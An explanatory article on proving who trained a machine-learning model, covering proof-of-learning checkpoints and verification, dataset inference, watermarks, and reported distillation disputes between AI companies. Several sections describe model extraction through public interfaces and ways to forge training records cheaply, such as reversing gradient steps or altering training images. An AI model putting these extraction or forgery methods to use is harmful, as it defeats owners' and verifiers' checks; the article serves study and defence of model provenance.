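# Proving model ownership and training provenance: proof-of-learning and dataset inference

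## What a model's owner may need to prove

Training provenance is the history of a machine-learning model: who trained it, on which data, by what steps, and whether it was derived from somebody else's model. The finished model shows almost none of this. It is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can claim to have made it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) found no way for the trainer of a released model to prove that they had trained it. They proposed that the trainer keep a record of the run that lets somebody else repeat parts of it. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed a statistical test for an owner who suspects theft, which checks whether a suspect model carries knowledge of the owner's private training set.

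Owners care about proof because training is expensive. Maini and colleagues cited an estimate of more than $4 million to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and training costs have risen steeply since.

### How training produces a model

The models in question are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The architecture is the plan that fixes how the weights combine with an input to give an output. Training begins with random weights and a set of examples, say photographs with the correct label attached to each. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the model's answers and the correct labels into one number. The gradient of the loss tells the trainer, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, moves every weight a short way in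 the direction that lowers the loss:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla L(W_{t-1})$$

Here $W_t$ is all the weights after step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate (a small number that scales the step) and $\nabla L$ is the gradient. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step changes the weight to 0.75.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so the trainer uses a small random batch of examples instead, hence the word "stochastic". One full pass through the data is an epoch. With 50,000 photographs and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and a run of 200 epochs takes 100,000. The trainer usually saves periodic copies of the weights, called checkpoints, if only to recover from a crash. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues' blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*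 (2021) points out that training is so noisy that two runs on different chips can end with very different weights, even if they start from the same weights and use the same batch order. Nobody can therefore predict the intermediate checkpoints, but the honest trainer already has them.

### How somebody takes a model

The most direct way to take a model is to steal its weights, through an insider or a break-in. A thief can also steal the training data and train a model from scratch. Some owners publish their weights for academic use and forbid commercial use, so a taker only has to ignore the licence. He will probably fine-tune the model first, which means training it a little longer on his own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so his copy no longer matches the original exactly.

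In model extraction, an attacker copies a model without access to its weights or training data. The attacker sends inputs to the model through its public interface, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give the same ones. If the interface returns a full list of probabilities, each answer provides a lot of information for training the copy. Even with only labels, the attacker can still use the model to label a large set of unlabelled examples.

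Distillation is the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The same post accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China called the American claims unfounded, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* (2026).

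Model extraction is hard to block because it can look like ordinary use. Anthropic's figures come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a volume that a busy paying customer could also reach. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot's blog post *Is this model mine?* (2021) had already made the general argument. A commercial service must answer its customers, and an extractor can word queries like theirs and spread them over many addresses. An owner can return less information with each answer, but this also makes the product worse for honest users. Maini and his colleagues concluded that owners cannot prevent theft and should learn to detect it afterwards.

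### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim "I did this training" is about work. For example, a small firm might give its photo archive to a contractor and pay for a long training run. The firm gets back a file of weights, but the contractor may have run only a tenth of the steps. Here the firm has to judge the claim. Jia and colleagues considered a larger version of this problem, in which a model's owner distributes the computation across many workers it does not trust. They also considered ownership disputes, which a court would judge. Their blog post argues that you own a model because you spent computation to train it, just as you own a car because you spent money to buy it.

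A model's owner may need to prove that another model derives from theirs. If a company sells translation through a website and a year later a rival's product makes the same odd mistakes, the company may sue. Matching mistakes make a weak case, since both models may have learned from the same public text. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported OpenAI's allegation of 30 September 2026 against Moonshot, which has denied building its models by distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) noted that similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained on another's responses. Even firm proof of descent would leave a legal question open. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft at all if copyright does not cover a model's outputs.

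Sometimes the claim to be proved is that a model was trained on particular data. For example, patients might allow a hospital to use their scans for one study, and somebody might later suspect that a commercial diagnostic model was trained on them. A data-protection regulator would want to know whether it was. Maini and colleagues suggested that their test could also help show whether a developer had used a sensitive dataset for a purpose other than the one stated when the data were collected.

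People confuse these claims because all of them are true when an honest firm trains its own model on its own data. But a thief who extracts the translation model also trains a model. He rents the chips, runs the steps and can save every checkpoint, so a faithful record of his run would support "I did this training" even though his model derives from somebody else's. By contrast, when two firms train separately on the same public dataset, both models learn from that data but neither derives from the other. Dataset inference treats traces of the owner's data as evidence that a model derives from the owner's model, which is valid only if the data really were private.

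### Two older tools

Before 2021, an owner who wanted to recognise a stolen copy normally used a watermark, a behaviour deliberately trained into the model. For example, the owner of an image classifier might add to its training data a few hundred pictures of dogs with a small yellow square in the corner, all labelled "aeroplane". No ordinary model would give that answer, so if a suspect model repeatedly gives it, that is evidence of copying.

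Maini and colleagues in Toronto objected that the owner must plan the watermark before training or else retrain, which is no help for a model already in use. They also objected that watermarking reduces accuracy, because part of the model's capacity goes to a task that no customer wants. Their most serious objection concerned extraction. The yellow squares are unrelated to the data the model is meant for, so a thief who queries it with ordinary photographs may never trigger the watermarked behaviour, and his copy can lack the watermark. They granted that some newer watermarks survived extraction or distillation, but with a loss of performance. Maini and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2023), an independent study that tested their method, also concluded that most ownership checks based on watermarks or on fingerprints (traits that a model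 has without anyone planting them) are not secure enough or need too much computation.

Membership inference, which came out of privacy research, is an attack in which an outsider guesses whether a particular example, such as one patient's record, was in a model's training set. The guess usually relies on the model's confidence, since models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. A single example gives an owner very little evidence, and even less as the training set grows and the model memorises less of each item. Maini and colleagues showed that for a simple linear classifier with 50,000 training examples, the best guess about a single example was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their remedy was to test many examples together, which suits an owner better than an attacker because the owner knows which examples were used in training.

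### What a statistical test can establish

Combining many weak signals requires a hypothesis test. Suppose an owner suspects a rival's image classifier. She picks 20 images at random from her private training set, pairs each with a similar image she never used, and records which image in each pair the rival's model classifies more confidently. The null hypothesis is that the rival had no access to her data or her model. If it is true, each image in a pair is equally likely to get the higher confidence, so the 20 results behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. If the model is more confident on her private image in 16 of the pairs, the p-value is about 0.6%, the chance of getting 16 or more heads in 20 tosses. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

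A test's false positive rate is the share of independent models, those trained without access to the owner's model or data, that it wrongly accuses. If the owner accuses whenever she counts 16 or more, the rate is 0.6%. If she tests 1,000 models, 5 of them stolen, and catches all 5, she will make about 11 accusations, more than half of them false, although each had a p-value under 1%. The p-value is therefore not the probability that the rival is innocent, though it is easily misread that way, as it is in Maini and colleagues' blog post.

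Maini and colleagues define the task so that the owner sets two limits in advance, one on the false positive rate and one on the number of private examples she will reveal, since an example shown to a court or to the suspect stops being private. The test then returns either a finding of theft or "inconclusive", so it cannot clear a suspect. Their procedure compares average confidence on the two groups of images instead of counting wins, and they reported that fewer than 60 private examples were enough with the false positive rate limited to 1%.

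The calculated false positive rate is reliable only if the coin-toss assumption holds. If the owner's private images are sharper or more typical than the ones she compares them with, an independent model will also be more confident on them, and the true false positive rate may be many times the calculated one.

### The group behind the papers

Nicolas Papernot, the senior author of both 2021 papers, came to Toronto from Google Brain, Google's AI research unit. The move was planned for autumn 2019, according to Applied ML Days' *Nicolas Papernot*. He had co-written CleverHans, an open-source library for measuring how well models withstand attacks, first released in 2016, and his laboratory publishes under the same name. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists him as an associate professor at Toronto, a faculty member of the Vector Institute and a co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's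 research program at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

dblp's *Nicolas Papernot*, a bibliography last updated in February 2026, gives the order in which the work on ownership appeared:

- 2020: Papernot co-wrote two papers on the attacker's side, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* and *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, the latter on extracting language models through their interfaces.
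- 2021: *Dataset Inference*, *Proof-of-Learning* and *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* came out at three different conferences. The watermarking paper had circulated as a preprint since February 2020.
- 2022: *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* turned to slowing extractors down, and *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* took the test beyond classifiers.
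- 2023: *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* criticised the group's own scheme. All seven authors of the original paper were among its eight.
- 2024: *LLM Dataset Inference* applied the idea to large language models, and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* went back to the question of what it means to steal a model.

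## Recording a training run and checking it by repetition

Proof-of-learning relies on checkpoints from earlier in training, which a thief with only the finished weights lacks. In the protocol that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, the prover, who claims to have trained the model, saves these checkpoints during the run. A verifier, such as a court's expert, later repeats parts of the run and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. The protocol assumes that the verifier is honest.

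The simplest way to check someone else's computation is to repeat it. Jia and colleagues combined repetition with an idea from proof-of-work, in which Bitcoin miners show that they have spent computing power by solving puzzles that require a lot of it. In proof-of-learning, training takes the place of the puzzle, so the prover trains as usual and only has to save more files.

### What the prover saves

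The record, or proof-of-learning, has four parts:

- the weights after every $k$ steps, where $k$ is the checkpointing interval
- the batch indices, which list the training examples that went into each step
- a data signature for each step, a short string computed from the examples in the batch
- the settings, such as the architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes)

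The checkpoints take up most of the space. A run of $T$ steps needs $T/k$ of them, each as large as the model, so the record grows with the length of the run. Jia and colleagues had hoped for a record of constant size but did not achieve it. They halved the storage by saving each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which added very little error to the check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the idea of repetition, also saves the optimiser's internal state. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and a verifier needs these to resume the run from a checkpoint.

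Batch indices are enough if the training data are public, because the verifier can look up the examples. If the data are private, the prover publishes only the signatures and hands over examples when the verifier asks. The verifier recomputes the signatures and compares them with the published ones. Jia and colleagues call this lazy verification. The signatures act as a commitment, a published value that fixes the data without revealing them. Without the signatures, a dishonest prover could publish made-up checkpoints, wait to see which ones the verifier picked, and then construct examples that lead from one to the next.

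A signature shows that the examples are the ones the prover used for the record, but not that they were ordinary examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this gap to forge records in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*.

### Sealing the record

When training ends, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key so that only the verifier can read it. The prover then signs the encrypted file with their own private key and publishes it with a timestamp or in a public ledger. Publishing only the signature also works and avoids uploading every checkpoint.

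Encryption stops a thief from reading the record and presenting its contents as his own. He could still copy the encrypted file, sign the copy and claim to have published first, but his timestamp would be later than the prover's. Because the record is encrypted with the verifier's key, the prover needs that key before any dispute exists. A permanent arbitration body could publish its key in advance, but an expert whom a court appoints years later could not.

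### What each side should have to spend

Jia and colleagues stated their aims as a comparison of average costs, counting both computation and storage:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

$C_V$ is the work the verifier does to check the record, $C_T$ is the work the prover does to train the model, and $C_A$ is the work an adversary does to forge a record. The left-hand inequality means that checking should take no more work than training, and the right-hand one means that forging should take at least as much. A thief can always retrain the model from scratch, but Jia and colleagues do not count this as cheating, since he gains nothing from the theft. They supported the right-hand inequality with experiments and a conjecture but did not prove it, and other researchers soon forged records with less work than training takes.

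The check was also meant to succeed when the verifier and prover use different hardware, which is hard because different chips give slightly different results for the same calculation.

### Checking where the run began

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and record those steps accurately. Every step would pass verification, and the thief could claim that the starting weights were random and happened to work well.

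Trainers normally draw the starting weights at random, usually from a bell-shaped or flat distribution whose width depends on the size of the layer (one stage of a network's calculation). The prover must choose the claimed distribution from a public list, so that nobody can invent one to fit stolen weights. The verifier applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer. For every value, the test compares the share of the layer's weights below it with the share that the claimed distribution predicts, and converts the largest gap into a p-value. The verifier rejects the starting weights if any layer's p-value is below a level chosen in advance.

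Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, which they also used for their other reproduction measurements. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a public dataset of small photographs in 10 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images. Both models trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, with 128 images per batch.

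At least one layer of ResNet-20 failed the test at the 1% level after an average of 7 training steps, when the model classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. ResNet-50 failed after a single step. A thief therefore cannot pass off even a barely trained model as a randomly initialized one.

The test can also reject an honest start, because it examines many layers. If a model has 20 layers and the verifier tests each at the 1% level, a random start will fail on at least one layer about 18% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). Jia and colleagues suggest a stricter level only where the layers do not start independently of each other, but the 18% figure is for independent layers. Dividing the level by the number of layers brings the false alarm rate back to about 1%. This weakens the test only slightly, since the p-values in their experiments fell almost to zero within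 a few steps.

### Models that start from other models

Many trainers start from a model that already works well on another task, and its weights cannot pass as random. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a chain of trust, in which the new record must come with an earlier published record for the starting model. That record may depend on another, and so on back to a random start. A verifier who keeps a list of records that have already passed can look up the earlier ones instead of checking them again.

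The chances of passing multiply along the chain, so if each honest record passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes about 86% of the time. Jia and colleagues accept that very long chains would not work. The rule also means that an honest firm that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and documents every step has no valid proof if the model's original maker never published a record.

### Choosing which steps to repeat

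Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier repeats only a few of the intervals between consecutive checkpoints. For each epoch, the verifier measures how far the weights moved in each interval and picks the $Q$ intervals with the largest distances. For each one, the verifier checks the data signature, loads the checkpoint at the start of the interval, and runs $k$ training steps with the recorded batches and settings. If the result is further than a threshold $\delta$ from the next recorded checkpoint, the verifier rejects the whole record.

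Checking the largest updates makes sense because trainers keep genuine updates small to avoid overshooting, while a crude forgery contains at least one big jump. For example, a thief could train a new model from a random start, switch to the stolen weights, and fine-tune them a little. Every step would be genuine except the switch. When Jia and colleagues built such records, the switch was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and far larger than any real step. A verifier who checked the largest step in each epoch would find it, while one who checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would find it only once in 390 attempts on average.

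Nguyen and colleagues choose which segments to check at random, and only after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. This is meant to catch a trainer who fabricates many segments of the run. If a tenth of the segments are fake, 20 random draws will include at least one fake about 88% of the time. Checking the largest updates instead is good for finding a single jump in the weights.

Jia and colleagues recognised that a forger who knows $Q$ could make $Q$ genuine but oversized updates in every epoch, so that the verifier checks those and never checks the jump. They suggested using a larger $Q$, adding some random checks, or regularly testing the model's accuracy, which oversized updates would probably damage. But Zhang and colleagues note that $Q$ cannot exceed the number of complete intervals in an epoch, which is 3 if an epoch has 390 steps and $k$ is 100.

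### Why a repeated run comes out differently

Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

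Real machines keep more digits, but training involves a very large number of sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most training, may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Some chips round once when they calculate $a \times b + c$ and others round twice, and some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. The same seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, also gives different random numbers on different makes of chip.

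Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the small differences feed into everything that follows. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen showed that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Jia and colleagues described the effect by adding a noise term to the training step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla L(W_{t-1}) + z_t$$

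Here $z_t$ is the random error from hardware and low-level software at step $t$. Assuming that the errors at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution, they proved that the entropy of the run, a measure of how many different paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise could push the weights in just two ways at each step, there would be 1,024 paths after 10 steps and more than a million after 20.

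Jia and colleagues concluded from the theorem that nobody can reproduce a long run exactly, so a verifier should check short stretches, each starting from a checkpoint that the prover recorded, to keep errors from building up. The theorem gives the number of paths but not the distance between them. A verifier needs that distance to choose a threshold, so Jia and colleagues measured it.

### How far apart the repeated runs ended

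The reproduction error is the distance between a recorded checkpoint and the one that the verifier gets by repeating the same steps:

$$\varepsilon(t) = d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k})$$

Here $W'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's version of the weights. There are several ways to measure the distance $d$. The $\ell_1$ distance adds up the absolute differences over all the weights, so if only two weights differ, by 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.7. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, which would be 0.5 for the same weights.

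To judge whether a distance between models is large, Jia and colleagues trained pairs of models independently, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders, and called the average distance within a pair $d_{\text{ref}}$. For ResNet-20 the $\ell_1$ value was about 27,200. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives the model's size as about 270,000 weights, so two unrelated models differ by roughly 0.1 per weight on average. The normalised error is the largest reproduction error divided by $d_{\text{ref}}$. A value near 1 means that the repeated model is as far from the recorded one as an unrelated model would be.

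The table gives the normalised $\ell_1$ errors that Jia and colleagues found when they repeated runs with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order.

| Model and data | Whole run repeated | Whole run, deterministic operations | Single steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.002 |

A verifier who repeated the whole ResNet-20 run would end up with a model about as far from the prover's as an unrelated model would be. Repeating one step at a time gave an error of around 0.0001 per weight. The other distance measures showed the same contrast, although on CIFAR-100 the whole-run error was lower by some of them (0.815 by $\ell_2$).

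The PyTorch training library has a setting, called deterministic operations, that restricts the sources of randomness. It nearly halved the error for ResNet-20 but made no difference for ResNet-50, probably because it doesn't control that model's main source of randomness. It also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues got a smaller error on CIFAR-10 by leaving the setting off and saving one checkpoint per epoch. The learning rate hardly affected the error unless they set it to 1, which probably made training unstable.

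These results are from 2021, and the claim that nobody can repeat a long run exactly no longer holds in general. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* demonstrated exact repetition of full training runs across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further with a language model of 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum and the source of every random number, so that anyone can replay a chosen step on an ordinary processor or a different make of GPU and get the same bits. Their training ran at about a fifth of the speed of an optimised PyTorch version.

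Some large developers may already have part of this. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues warn that determinism means getting the same result on the same machine, and that an outside verifier will often have a different machine.

Exact repetition would also reduce storage. Jia and colleagues considered replacing the saved weights with hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if any part of the input changes. They rejected this because the verifier's weights would always differ a little from the prover's, so the hashes would never match. If the weights are identical to the last bit, the verifier can compare hashes and needs no threshold.

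### Placing the threshold

Without exact repetition, the verifier has to tolerate some error. The threshold $\delta$ must be larger than the biggest reproduction error of an honest run, and smaller than the distance between independent models:

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

In their blog post, Jia and colleagues say they set $\delta$ about a hundred times smaller than $d_{\text{ref}}$ in practice. For ResNet-20, this allows an average difference of about 0.001 per weight, ten times the error they measured for single steps.

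Honest provers need such a margin because they must pass every check. Suppose a verifier checks one interval in each of 200 epochs, and an honest interval passes 99.9% of the time. If the checks are independent, as Jia and colleagues assume, the whole record passes about 82% of the time. For an honest prover to pass 99% of the time, each interval would have to pass about 99.995% of the time.

A verifier that sets the threshold $\delta$ too high will accept dishonest records. $d_{\text{ref}}$ is a poor guide to the upper limit because it is the distance between two finished models, and the weights move much less than that in a single interval. Suppose the weights normally move 5 units in an interval and the verifier sets $\delta$ at 8. A prover could then record the same checkpoint twice, with no training in between. The verifier would repeat the steps, get weights 5 units from the recorded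 checkpoint and accept the record.

The size of a normal update is a more useful guide. One of Jia and colleagues' rules of thumb sets $\delta$ to the average size of a few updates. This is reasonable for long intervals, but if $k$ is 1, the tolerance is as large as a typical step. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the error by the distance the weights moved in the segment, so a prover who skipped the work would have an error of about 100%.

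Jia and colleagues said that $\delta$ has to be calibrated for each combination of hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpointing interval and training settings, and suggested that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges. A year later, Fang and colleagues were more pessimistic about their own group's scheme. They argued that nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so a verifier cannot tune $\delta$ to accept every legitimate step and reject every false one. They also insisted that the verifier should choose $k$. They pointed out that the values Zhang and colleagues used in one experiment, $k = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, allow the model to be 10% different after each 100 steps.

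### What a choice of k costs

The checkpointing interval affects the prover's storage, the verifier's work and the amount of private data that changes hands. The verifier repeats $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps in a run of $E$ epochs. Jia and colleagues also give a formula for the share of the training data that the verifier can expect to see, where $S$ is the number of steps in an epoch:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

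$Qk/S$ is the chance that a given example falls within the checked intervals in one epoch. The following figures are calculated from these formulas for the ResNet-20 run ($E = 200$, $S = 390$, 78,000 steps in total), with $Q = 1$ and four bytes per weight.

| $k$ | Checkpoints stored | Storage | Steps repeated | Share of training repeated | Share of images revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% | 40% |
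| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% | practically all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% | all |

With $k = 100$, the verifier repeats about a quarter of the training. Each epoch reveals about a quarter of the images, and the verifier has seen 95% of them after 10 epochs. Lazy verification therefore delays the release of private data but does little to limit it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that sharing data with the verifier can be undesirable and propose using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating with data that one side keeps hidden, although this would make the check require more computation.

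The last row shows that verification takes as much computation as training when $k = 390$. This interval is a whole epoch, so checking even one interval per epoch repeats the entire run, and the left-hand cost inequality holds only as an equality. This undermines one of the paper's more attractive findings. Jia and colleagues showed that the reproduction error is still well below 1 at this interval, and a prover who uses it needs no extra storage because trainers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway.

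A small $k$ is better for the verifier in every respect, but it requires the prover to store more checkpoints. The storage is manageable for ResNet-20, which is tiny by current standards. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of their 1.6-billion-weight model. At four bytes per weight, each checkpoint would take about 6.4 GB, and the full run of roughly 85,000 steps would need more than 5 TB. With $k = 10$, the total would be over 50 TB. Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the trainer commit to one epoch of checkpoints at a time. The verifier then picks the segments to check, and the trainer deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests on models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

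### Checking work that others do

Proof-of-learning can also check untrusted workers in distributed training. Each worker receives batches of data from the model's owner, runs some training steps and regularly synchronises its weights with the owner. Some workers may be Byzantine, meaning that they return wrong results because of hardware failure or sabotage. Earlier researchers had designed training methods that tolerate some Byzantine workers. With proof-of-learning, each worker acts as a prover and the owner acts as the verifier, who can repeat some of a worker's steps before accepting the result.

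Several of the difficulties in an ownership dispute disappear here. The owner supplied the data, so checking reveals nothing new. The owner knows the starting weights and the settings, and does not need to test whether those weights were random. Nobody has to establish who published first, and the owner can insist on a small $k$ in the contract.

The firm that sent its photo archive to a contractor could check the work in the same way. If the firm ordered the ResNet-20 run with $k = 100$, the contractor would have to deliver 780 checkpoints. If he did only a tenth of the training, he would have 78 genuine checkpoints and would have to fabricate the other 702. Whether the firm caught him would depend on $\delta$ and on which intervals it repeated.

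The main obstacle is the computing and storage that checking requires. A firm that hires a contractor because it has too little hardware may be unable to repeat a quarter of the run. With $k = 10$ it would repeat 2.6% of the run, but the contractor would have to store and send ten times as many checkpoints. Exact repetition removes the uncertainty about $\delta$, but a fivefold slowdown like the one Donaghy and colleagues reported would add far more computing time than repeating a quarter of an ordinary run.

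Gensyn, whose business depends on checking training done by suppliers it does not trust, rejected having a trusted party repeat every task because this would take too much extra computation. It judged that cryptographic proofs also require too much computation for large-scale machine learning, at least for now. It counted proof-of-learning among the methods that give up strong security guarantees for efficiency, and chose a different approach.

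## Why forging a record was thought costly, and how it was done cheaply

An owner gains nothing from keeping a record if a thief with the finished weights can make an equally convincing one with less computation than training takes. In 2021 Jia and colleagues argued that no thief could, even one who knows the model's weights, architecture, loss, optimiser and other settings, and who has the whole training dataset and may alter it. Their thief lacks only the owner's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches, and the random errors of the owner's hardware. That same year a team at Zhejiang University forged records under these conditions, and the Toronto group later did so with almost no computation.

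### Four kinds of forgery

Jia and colleagues sorted forgeries by what the forger ends up with:

- an exact copy of the owner's record, made by repeating the owner's run ("retraining-based")
- a different but valid record that ends at the stolen weights ("stochastic")
- an invalid record that the verifier accepts anyway ("structurally correct")
- a valid record for a modified model that performs as well as the stolen one ("distillation-based")

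A record is valid if training on each recorded batch, with the recorded settings, leads from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier repeats only some of the steps and tolerates an error up to the threshold $\delta$, so an invalid record can pass. A record counts as a forgery only if producing it takes less computation than honest training.

Modified models got the least attention. A thief can fine-tune a stolen model, or delete its least important weights, without losing much accuracy. His training record still needs initial weights, and weights taken from a trained model fail the test for random initialization. He could instead train a new model on the stolen model's outputs, and Jia and colleagues accept that proof-of-learning cannot connect this copy to the original.

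### Retracing the owner's run

Jia and colleagues called an exact copy of a training run impossible, based on a theorem that a run's entropy grows in proportion to its length. The proof uses the fact that the next weights depend only on the current weights, the batch and the settings, not on earlier steps, so every step adds the same amount of entropy. Even if the noise added only one bit per step, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would allow $2^{78{,}000}$ paths, and a forger who repeated the run would have practically no chance of following the same one.

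The theorem depends on noise in training, and developers who can now reproduce a training run bit for bit have removed that noise. This hardly helps a forger, who would still have to guess the owner's starting weights and batch order.

### Running the training backwards

A forger who has the final weights might try to work backwards from them, one step at a time, until he arrives at something that looks like a random start. To undo one step he has to find earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that satisfy

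$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \nabla L(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

This equation is the ordinary training step rearranged. The forger knows $W_t$, but he cannot solve directly for $W_{t-1}$ because it appears both on its own and inside the gradient. He can instead use a numerical method, guessing a value, checking how far the left-hand side is from zero, and guessing again.

Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 0.8, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on a loss whose gradient at $w$ is $w^3$. To reverse the last training step, the forger needs a $w$ for which $w - 0.1w^3 = 0.8$. A guess of 0.85 gives 0.789, 0.86 gives 0.796, and 0.865 gives 0.800. This took the forger three gradient computations, compared with one for the owner's original step.

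Jia and colleagues argued that inverting a training run takes at least as much computation as the run itself. However good the guesses, the forger must evaluate the equation for each step at least once to confirm a solution, and each evaluation requires a gradient, which accounts for nearly all the computation in a training step. In their tests, the solvers needed about ten times as many gradient computations as training, or more.

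The equation can also have several solutions. In the example, 2.64 and −3.5 lead to 0.8 as well. Jia and colleagues expressed this as a second result about entropy:

$$H(W_{t-1} \mid W_t) = H(z) + H(\eta \nabla L(W_{t-1}) \mid W_t)$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the earlier weights given the later ones. $H(z)$ is the entropy that hardware noise adds to a forward step. The last term is never negative, so the backward process is at least as unpredictable as the forward one. That term is zero only if the later weights completely determine the gradient. They suspected that real networks have several paths through the same weights, because their backward runs varied widely, but they left the proof to others.

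The forger could save work by taking fewer, longer steps backwards. This was tested 35 times by training LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, for 5 epochs and then undoing 50 steps. With learning rates above 0.0001, the error grew quickly after a few steps, so the records were invalid. Undoing 50 steps of ResNet-20 gave a normalised $\ell_2$ error of 0.048, compared with 0.001 when a verifier repeats honest single steps.

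The backward runs also failed to reach starting weights that looked randomly initialized. When Jia and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps and then reversed all 50, at least one layer failed the test for random initialization with a p-value of about $10^{-28}$.

### What the argument left open

The lower bound covers a forger who undoes as many training steps as the owner took. For a forger who takes fewer steps, the only evidence came from experiments on short stretches of training with small models. Jia and colleagues conjectured more generally that inverting a training sequence with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. The conjecture does not cover other ways of forging a record.

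The entropy results do not show that forging a record takes a lot of computation, because they concern the number of possible training paths, not the computation needed to find one. A huge number of paths makes the owner's own path hard to find, but it does not hinder a forger who will accept any path that ends at the right weights, and it might even help him.

The conjecture also does not cover records that the forger builds forwards. Jia and colleagues showed that a verifier who checks the largest updates catches a record spliced together from two runs. They also considered a forger who pulls the weights towards the stolen ones by adding a term to the loss function. Because the record includes the loss function, the forger would have to disclose the stolen weights long before his supposed training had reached them.

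A forger might instead alter the training images so that training moves the weights toward the stolen ones. Jia and colleagues argued that he could not use gradients to find these alterations, because the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones does not depend on the images. That is true before a training step, but the weights after the step do depend on the images in the batch, and the Zhejiang team started from that dependence.

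### Altered images and invented checkpoints

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Zhang and colleagues applied the same technique to training data. They adjusted the pixels of ordinary training images, too little for a person to notice, until training on those images changed the weights as they wanted. The signatures in the record did not prevent this, because the forger computes them from the altered images.

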